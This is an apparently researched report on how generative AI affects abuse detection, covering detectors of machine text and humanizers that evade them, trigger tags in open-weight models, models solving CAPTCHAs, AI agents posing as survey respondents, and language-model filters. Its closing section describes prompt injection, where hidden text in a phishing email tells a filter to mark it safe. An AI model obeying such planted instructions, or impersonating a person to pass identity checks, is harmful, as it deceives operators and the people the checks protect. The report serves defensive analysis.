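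The two results are consistent because the bound applies to whatever the detector judges at once, whether that is one email or a thousand. But in the basic version of their result, Chakraborty and colleagues assume that the texts are independent and all come from the same source, either a person or a machine. That assumption fails when an account mixes its owner's posts with a model's. It also fails for a hundred near-copies of one post, which contain little more evidence than a single copy.

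Email filters often cannot collect enough text to tell whether a model wrote it. A phishing message may be the only one a recipient gets from that address. A provider could pool the messages of a whole campaign, but it would first have to identify them as one campaign, which is difficult when each is worded differently. A shared link would connect them, but the provider could then block the link without using a detector. Pooling is more useful to researchers, who can estimate how much spam is machine-written even with a detector too unreliable to judge single messages.

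### Detectors against rewritten text

In the first experiments, paraphrasing greatly reduced detection. In 2023 Sadasivan and colleagues had a model paraphrase watermarked texts several times, and detection fell from 99.3% to 9.7% at a false positive rate of 1%. The models and detectors in those experiments are now old, and one of the paraphrasing programs from that time is now much less effective. Shill and Nandi (2026), in *Attacking Only Half the Data*, applied that program once to each text and tested nine freely available detectors. The share of texts that Binoculars caught fell only from 74% to 68%.

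Newer rewriting methods have had very different results. In *ARB*, Perrone and Romano (2026) had four small open-weight models write texts and then rewrite them. In *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity*, Karr, Khvatskii and colleagues (2026) took research abstracts that Google's Gemini had written or edited and ran them through a commercial "humanizer", a service that rewrites machine text so that detectors classify it as human-written. In *Humanized but Still True?*, Wang, Zhu and Chen (2026) used an open-weight humanizer on passages that models had reworded from US federal agency publications. Besides the usual detectors, they tested Jev, a general-purpose model that they simply asked who had produced the text.

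| Study | Detector | Rewriting method | False positive rate | Caught before rewriting | Caught after rewriting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perrone and Romano | Binoculars | The same model again | 1% | 93.5% | 83.0% |
| Perrone and Romano | Fast-DetectGPT | The same model again | 1% | 91.2% | 78.3% |
| Shill and Nandi | Binoculars | Synonyms for about a fifth of the words | 1% | 74% | 30% |
| Karr and colleagues | Pangram | Commercial humanizer | 0% | 80.6% | 1.5% |
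| Karr and colleagues | GPTZero | Commercial humanizer | 0% | 55.8% | 4.0% |
| Wang and colleagues | Jev | Open-weight humanizer | 5% | 73% | 57% |
| Wang and colleagues | Binoculars | Open-weight humanizer | 5% | 5% | 8% |

The false positive rates in the table come from unaltered human text. The figures from Karr and colleagues are for abstracts published from 2013 to 2015, years before the release of ChatGPT.

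Most machine text remains detectable after the same model rewrites it, presumably because the rewrite has the model's habits too. But when Perrone and Romano had models rewrite human text, the predictability tests Binoculars and Fast-DetectGPT caught only 15.1% and 30.8% of the rewrites. Criminals have plenty of human-written material to reuse, and the rewriting experiments on phishing and moderated posts started mainly from it. These results suggest that predictability tests would miss most rewrites of such text.

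The predictability tests did worst on passages that 2026 models had reworded for Wang and colleagues. Their AUROCs were 0.37 and 0.39, below chance, so they tended to score the human originals as more machine-like than the models' versions. The researchers had asked the models for wordy, abstract prose, so ordinary machine text may be easier to recognise. Jev did much better, but the researchers chose its threshold using the same human passages they tested it on. With the threshold set at 0.5 instead, it misclassified 24% of the human originals as machine-written.

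The evidence on commercial detectors conflicts. *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* (Jabarian and Imas, 2025) tested detectors on machine-written news, reviews, blogs and other texts that had been run through a humanizer called StealthGPT. Pangram still caught nearly all of the longer passages and most of the shorter ones, while GPTZero missed about half or more in most categories. On unaltered human text, Pangram's false positive rate was at most 0.1% and GPTZero's was about 0.7%. But in the study by Karr and colleagues a year later, Pangram caught almost none of the machine-written text.

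The two studies used different humanizers and different kinds of text, and either could explain the gap. Results for a single humanizer also vary. Karr and colleagues used Undetectable AI. In October 2026, on a public leaderboard that Wang and colleagues analysed, seven commercial detectors gave that service's output an average probability of 13% of being human, the lowest of 11 humanizers; the highest was 96%. The detectors may have become better at detecting Undetectable AI's output since Karr and colleagues tested it, or the leaderboard's essays, emails and marketing copy may be easier to judge than abstracts. In either case, one test of one humanizer is weak evidence of how long a detector will keep working.

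*DAMAGE* (Masrour, Emi and Spero, 2025), a paper by Pangram's developers, studied 19 humanizers and paraphrasing tools and found that many detectors failed on their output. The developers retrained Pangram's detector on altered text, and it remained robust with a low false positive rate, even against a model they had trained to defeat it. This was an adaptive attack, but the company's own staff carried it out. Pangram also says it has internal models that catch humanized text almost perfectly, but it does not release them because they flag too much human writing. Spam filter operators face the same trade-off when they lower the threshold for flagging a message.

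Freely available detectors did badly against an attacker that adapted to them. In *StealthRL*, Ranganath and Ramesh (2026) trained a paraphrasing model on the scores of two detectors. Four detectors, including two not used in its training, then caught an average of 2.4% of its output at a false positive rate of 1%.

Rewriting can damage the message as well. Wang and colleagues checked whether the 11 humanizers on the leaderboard preserved the numbers, names and quotations in a text. Depending on the humanizer, 35% to 65% of the documents that contained any of these had at least one changed or lost. Many of the changes were to quoted phrases, where new wording may do no harm. Excluding quotations, the range was 11% to 58%. A wrong name or invoice number could spoil a targeted phishing email, so a criminal would have to check the output or accept some failures.

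### What ordinary editing does to human text

Most of these tests alter only the machine-written texts and compare them with unaltered human ones. Shill and Nandi altered both, since people also run their writing through grammar checkers and copy it between programs that change its formatting. On one collection of texts, invisible characters led a detector to flag 98% of human documents at a threshold meant to flag 1%, and removing the characters brought the rate back to 1%. On another collection, two detectors flagged every human document containing these characters. A filter can therefore avoid this error by removing the characters before scoring the text, but it cannot restore words that someone has replaced with synonyms.

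Karr and colleagues had a model improve the prose of human-written abstracts, as a researcher might do before submitting a paper. Pangram flagged 64% to 80% of the results and GPTZero 38% to 49%. After humanization, each detector caught at most 4% of the machine-edited and machine-written abstracts. An honest author who polishes a text with a chatbot is therefore more likely to be flagged than someone who humanizes a text to deceive the detector, and cleaning cannot solve this problem.

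### Marks and tags in open-weight models

Watermarks avoid some of these problems because a detector looks for a deliberate signal instead of guessing from style. They work best when a company runs the model on its own servers, where users cannot switch the watermark off. But users can still try to remove it by having a different model rewrite the text. Sadasivan and colleagues add that every major model would need a watermark, since abusers could otherwise choose a model without one. They also show that people can learn to imitate a watermark, so that a detector wrongly attributes their text to the model.

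Open-weight models are harder to watermark because users run them on their own computers. Some watermarks depend on the software that selects each word, which users can replace. Developers can instead train a watermark into the model's parameters, but users can change those too. Changing the parameters can also undo the safety training that makes a model refuse harmful requests.

In *Paladin*, Pang, Meng and colleagues (2025) proposed a hidden tag that abusers might not notice. Before releasing a model, its developer trains it to add the tag to any phishing email it writes, while its other output stays almost unchanged. A mail filter then looks for the tag. Pang and colleagues meant the tags to survive later changes to the model, and reported a detection accuracy above 90%.

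*The Fragility of Trigger-Tag Mechanisms for Misuse Detection in Open-Weight LLMs* (Aremu, Baser and colleagues, October 2026) tested such tags against people who try to remove them. When nobody interfered, filters detected 61% to 100% of the phishing emails from models with trained-in tags, depending on the model and the type of tag. False positive rates were mostly 0% to 4%, but reached 17% in one configuration.

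Most of the tags disappeared when another model rewrote the emails, leaving detection rates of 1% or less. The most resistant type still had detection rates of 25% to 62%, but it also weakened when the researchers modified the model thatit was trained into. After the most damaging kind of modification, detection ranged from 0% to 47% across all the trained-in tags. The rewritten emails remained fluent and close in meaning to the originals. Aremu and colleagues did not test whether the rewritten emails would still deceive people, though the printed examples keep the false identity and the demand for payment.

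The researchers also made assumptions that favoured the tags. They supposed that every open-weight model carried a tag from its release, so abusers had no untagged model to choose. In reality, many untagged models are already available, and their developers cannot recall downloaded copies. Tags may still catch careless abusers, and could help investigators link an email to a model.

### Whether authorship is the right signal

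Even a perfect detector would help a spam filter only if models wrote a much larger share of spam than of legitimate mail. People increasingly use models for legitimate writing too. *Computational Approaches to Understanding Large Language Model Impact on Writing* (2025) estimates that by late 2024, models had helped with about 18% of the text in consumers' financial complaints and up to 24% of the text in corporate press releases. *Most biomedical publications show signs of LLM-assisted writing* (2026) estimates that 89% of biomedical papers had such help by the end of 2025. These figures do not cover ordinary email, but *Need or Reputation?* (2026) notes that assistants such as Gemini in Gmail already draft and rephrase sensitive business messages.

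Suppose a filter receives a million messages, half of them spam, and that language models wrote 80% of the spam and 20% of the legitimate mail. A filter that perfectly recognised machine-written text and blocked all of it would block 400,000 spam messages and 100,000 legitimate ones. SpamAssassin, at its default threshold, blocked about 300 legitimate messages per million.

Machine authorship would be worth more as one signal among several, but not a great deal. In this example, it raises the odds that a message is spam from 1:1 to 4:1, which is below the 5.5:1 that Dalvi and colleagues' filter required when one false positive counted as much as ten missed spams. If models come to write half of the legitimate mail, the odds fall to 1.6:1. They could drop below 1:1 if spammers humanize their messages and honest senders don't, because machine-like text would then be evidence that a message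 is legitimate.

Aremu and colleagues recommend that mail servers judge a message by its intent, its sender and its links, a check that the developer of an open-weight model cannot make after release. A phishing email has to ask for something, however a model words it. *LLM-Powered Intent-Based Categorization of Phishing Emails* (2025) reports that larger language models could infer this intent from the text with more than 95% accuracy. The study did not test emails that attackers had rewritten to hide the request, and the moderation experiments suggest that accuracy would fall on such emails.

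Authorship is a better signal where machine writing itself breaks the rules, as in product reviews that customers are supposed to write themselves. But many such texts are short, which makes them hard to judge. When Shill and Nandi cut documents to 50 words, Fast-DetectGPT caught 32% of the machine text, down from 72%, and another detector, RADAR, flagged 61% of the human texts. Pangram did much better on passages under 50 words in tests by Jabarian and Imas, with a false positive rate of at most 2.5% in any category. A rate of 2.5% would still wrongly flag 25,000 of every million genuine short reviews.

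## CAPTCHAs, survey checks, reviews and other tests of who is acting

Many services check who is acting as well as what they write. A website asks visitors to pick out the pictures of buses, a pollster puts a trick question into a survey, and an insurer asks for a photograph of the damage. These checks rely on tasks that are easy for a real customer and hard for anyone else. For years, programs struggled to read distorted letters, and a fraudster needed a long time to write a thousand fake positive reviews.

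The value of a check depends on how much better people do on it than programs. If *h* is the share of people who pass and *a* the share of programs, then for a visitor who passes,

odds of being a person = odds before the check × *h*/*a*

Suppose half of a site's visitors are programs, and the site uses a check to keep them out. If 94% of people and 1% of programs pass, the odds that a visitor who passes is a person are 94 to 1. If 70% of programs pass, the odds fall to about 1.3 to 1. A harder task can also make more people fail, and these are the check's false positives, so it helps only if it shuts out a larger share of the programs that would have passed than of the people.

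### CAPTCHAs

A CAPTCHA is a puzzle that websites use to keep automated programs out. According to a history by the United Nations University, the search engine AltaVista introduced the first known CAPTCHA in 1997 to stop programs from submitting web addresses in bulk, and spam fell by 95%. For years CAPTCHAs showed distorted text. As software got better at reading it, websites distorted it further, until people struggled too. Studies by the Baymard Institute found that people failed 8.66% of first attempts, and nearly 30% when capital letters mattered. Google, which bought the CAPTCHA service reCAPTCHA in 2009, moved to grids of pictures and then to checks that visitors do not see.

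Text puzzles no longer keep out the leading models. *HLL* (Song, Su and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models that could view and operate a web page, and four solved every text puzzle. The same models did much worse at clicking icons in the right order. The best at this, Claude Opus 4.6, succeeded 55.5% of the time. Across ten types of puzzle, Opus averaged 90.0%, Gemini 3.1 Pro 73.8% and GPT-5.4 70.0%.

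Picture puzzles have lasted longer. *Open CaptchaWorld* (Luo, Li and colleagues, 2025) used 20 types of puzzle and found that the best model solved 40.0% of them, while people solved 93.3%. *CaptchaArena* (Zhang, Fan and colleagues, 2026) introduced 4,000 new puzzles of the same 20 types. The table shows the share solved at the first attempt for seven types and on average.

| Puzzle | GPT-5.4 | Gemini 3.5 Flash | Claude Sonnet 4 | People |
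|---|---|---|---|---|
| Picking out an animal | 98.5% | 90.5% | 100.0% | 98.0% |
| Holding down a button | 100.0% | 100.0% | 100.0% | 98.0% |
| Choosing pictures in a grid | 64.0% | 62.5% | 39.5% | 65.5% |
| Matching a rotation | 22.0% | 70.0% | 40.5% | 100.0% |
| Sliding a piece into place | 13.5% | 40.0% | 16.5% | 99.5% |
| Adding up dice | 9.0% | 22.5% | 7.5% | 83.0% |
| Selecting patches of a picture | 9.0% | 12.5% | 12.0% | 73.5% |
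| Average of all 20 types | 49.4% | 69.2% | 55.6% | 94.1% |

Based on the best model's results, passing a puzzle in the 2025 test multiplied the odds that a visitor was a person by about 2.3. In the newer test, the factor was less than 1.4. The last two puzzle types in the table were best at distinguishing people from models, with factors of 3.7 for the dice and 5.9 for the patches, but they also rejected 17% and 27% of people. The human figures come from only two annotators, so the public might do better or worse.

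The averages for general-purpose models probably understate what a determined attacker could achieve. Zhang, Fan and colleagues trained a small open-weight model on similar puzzles, and its success rate rose from 11.4% to 71.7%, slightly above that of the best commercial model in the test. Before training, the model submitted an answer in only about a fifth of its attempts, so most of its failures came from not finishing the task rather than from wrong answers.

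A first version of the trained model solved 70.5% of the puzzles on the first attempt and 86.0% within five. If its chance of success had been the same on every puzzle, it would have solved 99.8% within five attempts, so its failures must be concentrated on puzzles it can rarely solve. A website could switch to those types of puzzle, but other models have different weaknesses. For example, GPT-5.4 succeeded 88.5% of the time at placing a dot precisely, which was one of the trained model's worst tasks.

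Results on a working CAPTCHA service also vary. Roundtable's *Benchmarking Leading AI Agents Against CAPTCHAs* gives success rates on Google's reCAPTCHA v2 of 60% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 56% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 28% for GPT-5. Roundtable sells a competing product, so it benefits if reCAPTCHA looks weak. But Sivakorn and Gottlieb (2026), in *Robot Visions*, report that free models run on their own computer passed 92.6% of 500 real reCAPTCHA sessions.

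### From puzzles to devices and behaviour

Providers had reasons to move away from puzzles before models could solve most of them. Harder puzzles annoy customers, as distorted text had shown, and a correct answer is weak evidence of who solved the puzzle. Invisible checks instead score the visitor's browser and device, how they use the page, and the history of their account or internet address. These checks require no effort from honest visitors and have no right answer for a model to work out.

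Sivakorn and Gottlieb note that reCAPTCHA relies increasingly on a visitor's reputation but still falls back on picture puzzles, which they consider the weakest part of its defence. A visitor whose reputation looks doubtful may therefore get a second chance on a test that programs can pass.

Song and colleagues tested a second version of eight puzzle types that checked both the answer and whether the clicks and movements fitted the way a person would solve the puzzle. Claude Opus 4.6's success rate fell from 88.0% to 23.8%, GPT-5.4's from 65.8% to 26.3% and Gemini 3.1 Pro's from 71.3% to 45.0%. Opus went from the highest success rate of the three to the lowest, so being good at puzzles did not make a model good at imitating a person.

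Those results came from general-purpose models that had not been adapted to the checks, so they give little evidence of how well the checks would hold up against an attacker who had adapted. Training had a large effect on puzzle scores in the CaptchaArena experiment and might have one here too, although Zhang, Fan and colleagues point out that their model acts in separate steps and cannot reproduce the continuous mouse movements that some detectors examine. Roundtable's *Benchmarking Bot Detection Systems Against Modern AI Agents* compared five invisible checks, including reCAPTCHA v3 and Roundtable's own, and found significant differences in how well they detected AI agents.

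Even a test that perfectly distinguished humans from programs would not perfectly detect abuse, because people increasingly use AI agents to shop or fill in forms for them. A site that blocks every program turns those customers away. If it lets their agents in, it has to judge the agents by their behavior.

### Online surveys

Many online surveys pay people to answer, which attracts some who lie about themselves or click at random. The Association for Psychological Science's *The Biggest Threat to Online Data Collection Is Humans, Not Bots* describes research that traced apparent bot activity to people abroad, often with little English, who fill in surveys for money. Some of them trade worker identification numbers from Amazon's Mechanical Turk (MTurk), a marketplace for small online tasks.

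In *No Easy Fix for Bogus Respondents in Online Opt-In Polls*, Mercer (2026) tested ways of removing bogus respondents from a Pew Research Center survey of 11,114 American adults, conducted in November 2024. The survey included four trap questions about things that practically nobody has done. One in ten respondents said they had visited the International Space Station, and 18% failed at least one of the four questions. Removing that 18% reduced the share of respondents who answered yes to at least 10 of 15 other questions from 7% to 1%.

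Checking identities worked less well. Pew matched the names and addresses of willing respondents to a national voter file and excluded everyone else, which removed 64% of the sample. The share who said yes to almost everything then rose to 12%. Most of the respondents who refused to give their details were careful ones. Some bogus respondents gave details that matched a real voter, though perhaps not their own.

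Trap questions catch people who do not read carefully, but language models rarely make that mistake. Westwood (2025), in *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research*, built an AI respondent that could complete a whole survey by itself. For each trial, the program gave a model an invented identity with an age, income, education and home state. It also gave the model a record of its earlier answers so that later ones would be consistent. The main experiments used OpenAI's o4-mini and ran each survey 300 times, with a new identity each time.

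The AI respondent made 10 errors in 6,000 attempts at standard attention checks, a pass rate of 99.8%. It never claimed to have done anything impossible, such as visiting the moon. Another kind of check uses tasks that are easy for a model but too hard for nearly all people, such as reciting the US Constitution, so completing one suggests that the respondent is a machine. The AI respondent declined 97.7% of those tasks. Its other answers were also plausible for the person it was supposed to be. When it posed as someone with a higher income, it reported paying more rent, and when it posed as someone over 65, it reported spending no time at children's sports events.

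When the pass rate *a* is 99.8%, *h*/*a* can hardly exceed 1. People make mistakes, so a perfect score on attention checks may even be slight evidence that the respondent is a machine.

Westwood also calculated how many false responses it would take to put the other candidate ahead in seven national polls from the last week of the 2024 US presidential campaign. The polls averaged about 1,600 respondents, and between 10 and 52 false responses would have been enough. That number depends on how close the race was. If a candidate leads by a fraction *m* in a sample of *n*, the other candidate needs more than *mn* extra responses to take the lead. For a sample of 1,600, 10 responses correspond to a lead of about 0.6 percentage points and 52 to one of about 3.3. People paid to lie could have had the same effect, however clever they were. AI respondents make this cheaper, but someone still has to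 get them into the sample, and Westwood expects polls that recruit by random dialling or from lists of addresses to be immune.

### Replies from survey researchers and panel firms

In *Reply to Westwood*, Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026) object that Westwood tested the respondent on surveys, not on the companies that supply participants. They distinguish three cases: a person who uses a chatbot for some answers, an agent that completes a survey when someone gives it the link, and an agent that remains undetected among a company's regular participants. They argue that Westwood demonstrated only the second. An agent in the third case would also need a credible account history and would have to pass checks that compare its behaviour across many surveys.

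Rothschild and colleagues also complain that Westwood did not release the code, so nobody else can test the respondent. Their reply has weaknesses too. PNAS, which had published Westwood's paper, rejected the reply, and two of the five researchers have ties to Prolific, a company that supplies survey participants.

One of the two, Prolific employee Andrew Gordon, adds in *The right safeguards can protect public opinion polls from AI pollution* that the AI respondent was not as human as it looked. It named nearly 75% of US state capitals correctly, far more than most people can, and Westwood never compared its answers with those of real participants. Gordon also argues that surveys pay too little to make fraud worthwhile when a company limits each person to one account and bans anyone it catches. Verasight, another supplier, makes a similar case in *Solving the “existential threat of large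 language models to online survey research”* (2025), citing its phone and location checks and its limits on how many surveys each person can take.

Gordon and colleagues then looked for AI agents in real survey data. According to Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?*, their April 2026 preprint covered about 4,800 responses from 12 companies, and Prolific's detector flagged fewer than 1% as probably not human. On MTurk, it flagged about 16% of 400 responses. In an earlier test, the detector had correctly identified all 125 surveys completed by AI agents and all 124 completed by people. But Prolific paid for the study and does not let outsiders examine the detector, as Westwood pointed out.

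The flagged answers were also too poor to have come from a current chatbot. The researchers gave the survey to three chatbots, which did better than people on nearly every measure. The flagged respondents were inconsistent and seemed not to understand the questions. Gordon concludes that most of the flagged respondents were simple scripts of a kind that has existed for decades.

### How many respondents are machines

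In October 2026, Zhang, Walatka and colleagues published *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms*. They tried 12 checks on 211 people who took a survey in person, on AI agents, and on participants from seven suppliers, and kept the five that few people but many agents failed. The best one looked at how respondents typed, for example whether their rhythm was unusually fast or regular. Others used tasks beyond most people's abilities, or prompt injection, which here meant instructions that a person can't see but a language model reads and may obey. The fifth was reCAPTCHA v3.

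| Source of respondents | Respondents | Failed the typing check | Failed at least one of the five |
|---|---|---|---|
| In person | 211 | 0.0% | 2.4% |
| Prolific | 200 | 1.5% | 6.0% |
| Verasight | 105 | 3.8% | 8.6% |
| CloudResearch Connect | 205 | 5.4% | 10.8% |
| Cint Theorem | 76 | 7.9% | 11.8% |
| Clickworker | 105 | 9.5% | 14.3% |
| Qualtrics | 102 | 11.8% | 19.6% |
| MTurk | 100 | 37.0% | 41.0% |

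The last column does not give the share of AI agents. Even supervised people sometimes failed, and people at home may look up answers or paste text from elsewhere. A simple script would probably fail the typing check too, which may explain much of the MTurk figure. If supervised people are a fair comparison and the checks catch every machine, about 3.7% of Prolific's respondents and 39.5% of MTurk's were machines or people behaving like them. Each group had only 100 to 200 respondents, so the 3.7% estimate is not clearly different from zero.

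In the April preprint, Prolific's detector flagged fewer than 1% of responses outside MTurk, whereas these checks flagged 6% to 20%. The difference is smaller than it looks, because the preprint used participants with high approval ratings and the two studies did not test for the same signs. Both found that MTurk, which stopped accepting new customers at the end of July 2026, was by far the worst source.

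The checks caught every commercial AI agent that worked alone, even with instructions adapted from Westwood's. They also caught all six agents that independent experts, who had not seen the survey, built to escape detection. These results are encouraging, but the study did not quite test Westwood's respondent, whose program also imitated human typing. When a person helped, one commercial agent's failure rate fell to 66.7%, though a flaw in the survey's design may have contributed.

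A seventh expert knew the checks in advance and could practise on the survey. This expert's agent was never detected, although the expert did not try to get past reCAPTCHA. This is the clearest example of an adaptive attacker in the survey research, and it suggests that the other agents failed largely because their designers did not know which checks to prepare for. Zhang, Walatka and colleagues therefore advise researchers to vary their checks.

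The successful agent took 22.5 minutes, compared with 8.2 for a person, and cost $6.23 to run for a survey that paid $1. Using it to earn money from surveys would lose money, but someone who wants to change a poll does not need to make a profit. The 52 responses in Westwood's most demanding example would cost about $324 to generate, so the main obstacle for that kind of attacker is getting 52 accounts into the sample.

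Machine responses can also distort ordinary research. The survey asked how ethical it was to use AI to complete surveys, and the average rating was 2.33 on MTurk and 0.86 among in-person participants. After the researchers removed everyone who had failed a check, the MTurk average fell to 1.22 and no longer differed significantly from the in-person average.

None of these checks solves the problem of real people who use chatbots. In a Prolific pilot study described in *Recognising and mitigating LLM Pollution in online behavioural research*, 45% of participants copied or pasted something on a page with an open question. Some may have had innocent reasons, but in an earlier sample that Westwood cites, 34.3% admitted using AI for such questions. An identity check will correctly pass these respondents, even if a model generated the opinions they submit.

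### Reviews and social media accounts

Product reviews depend more than surveys do on fakes being laborious to write. A shopper who sees 200 different reviews of a kettle assumes that many people bought it, since few sellers would take the trouble to make up that many. A language model can write all 200 in minutes, with different complaints and levels of enthusiasm. Detectors of machine-written text are of limited help with texts this short.

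The same applies to social media, where a model can give every account its own style. Westwood's experiment shows that a model can also keep an invented person's age, politics and education consistent over many questions.

Better writing does not hide what fake accounts have in common. Fake reviewers have to praise the same seller, and accounts in a political campaign have to promote the same cause, often at about the same time. If a product normally gets two reviews a day, 20 in one day would almost never happen by chance. A sale or a mention on television could also explain the increase, so a site should not remove reviews for their timing alone. It can also check whether the reviewers bought the product, when they opened their accounts, and whether the same group has reviewed other products together.

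An attacker can spread fake reviews over several months, but then each review has less effect and the accounts have to last longer. If a shop accepts reviews only from customers, the attacker also has to buy something for each fake review. Even if a language model writes the reviews for free, it does not reduce either of these burdens.

### Receipts, claims and identity documents

Receipts, photographs of damage and scans of identity documents have served as evidence partly because forging them convincingly took skill. Image generators are the main reason it now takes less. A language model can write the accompanying story, such as an insurance claim in which the dates and amounts agree.

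Inspecting the image is therefore becoming a weaker check, and it is more useful to compare the document with records the claimant doesn't control. A shop can confirm whether it issued a receipt for that amount, and a passport authority can confirm whether a number belongs to the person who presents it. Both checks fail if the forger has copied the details of a real purchase or stolen a real person's identity.

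A rise in detected forgeries does not show whether more forgeries go undetected, because an insurer that pays a false claim usually has no reason to look at it again.

### Generated songs and fake listeners

Streaming fraud also uses generators. Music services pool their royalties and divide them in proportion to each track's plays. If the pool is *R*, a musician with *s* plays out of *S* genuine ones receives *R* × *s*/*S*. Adding *F* fake plays reduces that to *R* × *s*/(*S* + *F*). The law firm Venable (2026) warns that fake plays can therefore divert money from real artists. If 8% of the plays a service pays for are fake, real artists earn 8% less.

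Playing one song millions of times is likely to attract attention, so Michael Smith, a musician from North Carolina, used music generators to produce many songs. He used up to 10,000 automated accounts at a time and collected more than $8 million in royalties, according to Compton's *Man used AI songs and 10,000 bots to collect $8M* (2026). Stereogum's *Botter Sentenced To Prison In First Criminal Streaming Fraud Case* (2026) puts the number of AI-generated tracks in the hundreds of thousands.

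WSOC TV's *Cornelius man sentenced to prison for streaming music fraud scheme* (2026) reports that Smith's accounts played such tracks 80.9 million times in one month of 2023. Spread evenly over 200,000 tracks, that would be about 400 plays each, or 13 a day, which is plausible for an obscure song with a few fans. Spread over 10,000 accounts, it would be about 270 plays a day each, or more than 13 hours of listening at three minutes a track. A large catalogue can therefore hide fraud much better from a filter that counts plays per song than from one that counts plays per account.

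A music distributor flagged Michael Smith's streams as abuse in March 2018 and warned that October that it would withdraw the releases, according to Novaknown's *Flagged as Abuse in 2018, Michael Smith's AI-song Bots Kept Getting Paid* (2026). The royalties still continued for another six years, so part of the failure came after detection.

Smith pleaded guilty to conspiracy to commit wire fraud in March 2026, and a federal judge sentenced him to 18 months in prison on 6 October, according to the US Department of Justice's *North Carolina Man Sentenced To 18 Months In Prison* (2026). *Music industry welcomes eighteen month prison sentence for streaming fraudster* (Cooke, 2026) reports that prosecutors had wanted closer to four years. The Justice Department calls it the first criminal case of music streaming fraud assisted by "super intelligence". That technology generated the songs and automated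 accounts played them, so the scheme did not depend on a language model persuading anyone.

StereoNET's *AI music now accounts for half of Deezer uploads* reports that the streaming service Deezer receives almost 90,000 fully AI-generated tracks a day, up from 10,000 in January 2025. These tracks made up more than half of new tracks on peak days in June 2026 but only 1% to 3% of plays. Music In Africa's *Deezer ramps up fight against AI music fraud* reports that Deezer found up to 85% of plays of AI-generated tracks in 2025 were fraudulent, compared with 8% of plays across its whole catalogue.

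These figures suggest that generated music accounts for a minority of the fraud Deezer detects. If AI tracks receive 3% of all plays and 85% of those are fraudulent, they contribute about 2.6 percentage points of the 8%, or just under a third. If they receive 1%, they account for about a tenth of the fraud. The rest of the fraud goes to music that is not fully AI-generated.

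## Filters that are themselves language models

Most filters score particular features of a text, such as its vocabulary or its similarity to earlier abuse. Increasingly, companies also have a language model judge the whole text. The operator gives the model instructions that describe what to block, along with the email, post or program to check. Such a filter can recognise abuse even when the wording is unfamiliar, so simple rewording helps attackers less. But the model reads the operator's instructions and the attacker's text together, so attackers can try to pass off their text as instructions.

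### Judging meaning instead of wording

A language model can recognise a phishing email's request for a password in almost any wording, whereas a conventional classifier may miss a request phrased in words that were rare in its training data. In the SoftHateBench experiment, GPT-5-mini caught far more of the most veiled hateful posts than older classifiers did. A model can also read a script and describe what it would do, regardless of its variable names, although this is still static analysis.

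Hasan, BusiReddyGari and colleagues tested GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and xAI's Grok-3 as phishing filters in *Phishing Email Detection Using Large Language Models* (2025). On 2,000 English emails, half of them phishing, the models were 95%, 94% and 88% accurate, respectively. The researchers then took 189 phishing emails that all three had caught and had GPT-4o reword them in polished business language. Grok-3 still caught every one, GPT-4o missed 4.2% and Claude missed 12.7%.

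These evasion rates are far below those of the word-swapping attacks in HateBench. But those attacks could try hundreds of versions of each post, while each of these emails was rewritten only once and kept all of its original requests. Language-model filters did much worse in EvoHarmBench, where the attacker revised posts after every rejection. Filters that judge meaning therefore seem to stop casual rewording, but not an attacker who can keep trying.

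A language model is also easier to adapt to a new policy. The operator of a conventional classifier has to collect and label new examples to change what it blocks, while the operator of a language model can edit the instructions. The effects of an edit are hard to predict, though. Hasan and colleagues tried several sets of instructions on 200 emails, of which 20 were phishing. With a short request for a verdict, Grok-3 caught 65% of the phishing, and 71% of the emails it flagged were phishing. With a list of five warning signs to look for, it caught 97.5%, but only 34% of the emails it flagged were phishing. The same list made GPT-4o worse on both measures.

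Adjusting the threshold of a conventional filter has a more predictable effect, because a lower threshold always blocks at least as much as a higher one. The models in this study returned only a label, so the operator had no threshold to adjust.

### When most mail is legitimate

GPT-4o's 95% accuracy comes from a test in which half the emails were phishing. If its errors fell equally on both kinds of email, it would block one legitimate message in twenty.

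Hasan and colleagues also tested the models on a more realistic mix of 170 legitimate emails and nine phishing ones, in English and in Bangla, Chinese and Hindi translations. Claude's false positive rate was 2.4% in English (four emails), 17.1% in Chinese, 24.7% in Hindi and 30.6% in Bangla (52 emails). GPT-4o's rate rose much less, from 10.0% in English to between 12.9% and 14.1% in the other languages. Grok-3's rate was 24.1% in English and over 40% in the other three.

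The cost of such errors depends on how much of the mail is phishing. If *π* is the share of phishing in the mail, *R* the share of phishing that the filter catches and *F* its false positive rate, then

share of blocked messages that are phishing = *πR* / (*πR* + (1 − *π*)*F*)

The table applies the measured rates to a million messages, 1% of them phishing.

| Model and language | False positive rate | Legitimate messages blocked | Share of blocked messages that are phishing |
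|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4, English | 2.4% | 23,760 | 27% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, Bangla | 30.6% | 302,940 | 3% |
| GPT-4o, English | 10.0% | 99,000 | 8% |
| GPT-4o, Bangla | 12.9% | 127,710 | 7% |

At SpamAssassin's old false positive rate of 0.06%, a filter would block about 600 of every million legitimate messages. Even Claude's rate on English messages is about 40 times higher, so none of these models could safely decide alone which mail to block. They would be more useful for checking messages that a cheaper filter has flagged as doubtful. If half of those messages were phishing, phishing would make up 97% of the English messages that Claude blocked and 77% of the Bangla ones.

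The language differences could have causes other than a poor grasp of Bangla. The Bangla emails were translations, and stilted phrasing can look like the bad grammar associated with phishing, so the models might wrongly flag fewer emails originally written in Bangla. All three models are also more than a year old. The test included only nine phishing emails per language, too few to give a good estimate of how much phishing the models would catch, but the difference between four false positives and 52 is too large to put down to chance.

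False positives could indirectly help an attacker who writes in Bangla, because an operator who receives thousands of complaints about lost mail will probably relax the filter for that language or switch it off. They do not help the attacker directly, since Claude caught all nine phishing emails in Bangla.

### Instructions and evidence in the same channel

Survey researchers have used prompt injection to detect AI agents, and attackers can use it against filters. A phishing email might contain text, hidden from the recipient, that instructs the filter to classify the message as safe.

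*Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (David C, 2025), from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, compares prompt injection with SQL injection, an older attack in which people broke into websites by typing database commands into forms, and poorly written sites ran them. Programmers solved this by sending commands and data to the database separately, so that the database never runs anything a visitor types. A language model has no such separation, because it receives everything as one sequence of text and predicts what comes next, regardless of who wrote each part.

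Developers can mark which part of the text is data, or train a model to give priority to the operator's instructions. David C expects such measures to make attacks harder but doubts they will ever prevent every attack. Blocking phrases that earlier attackers used is the weakest measure, because attackers can rephrase them in endless ways, just as spammers can reword messages to get past signatures.

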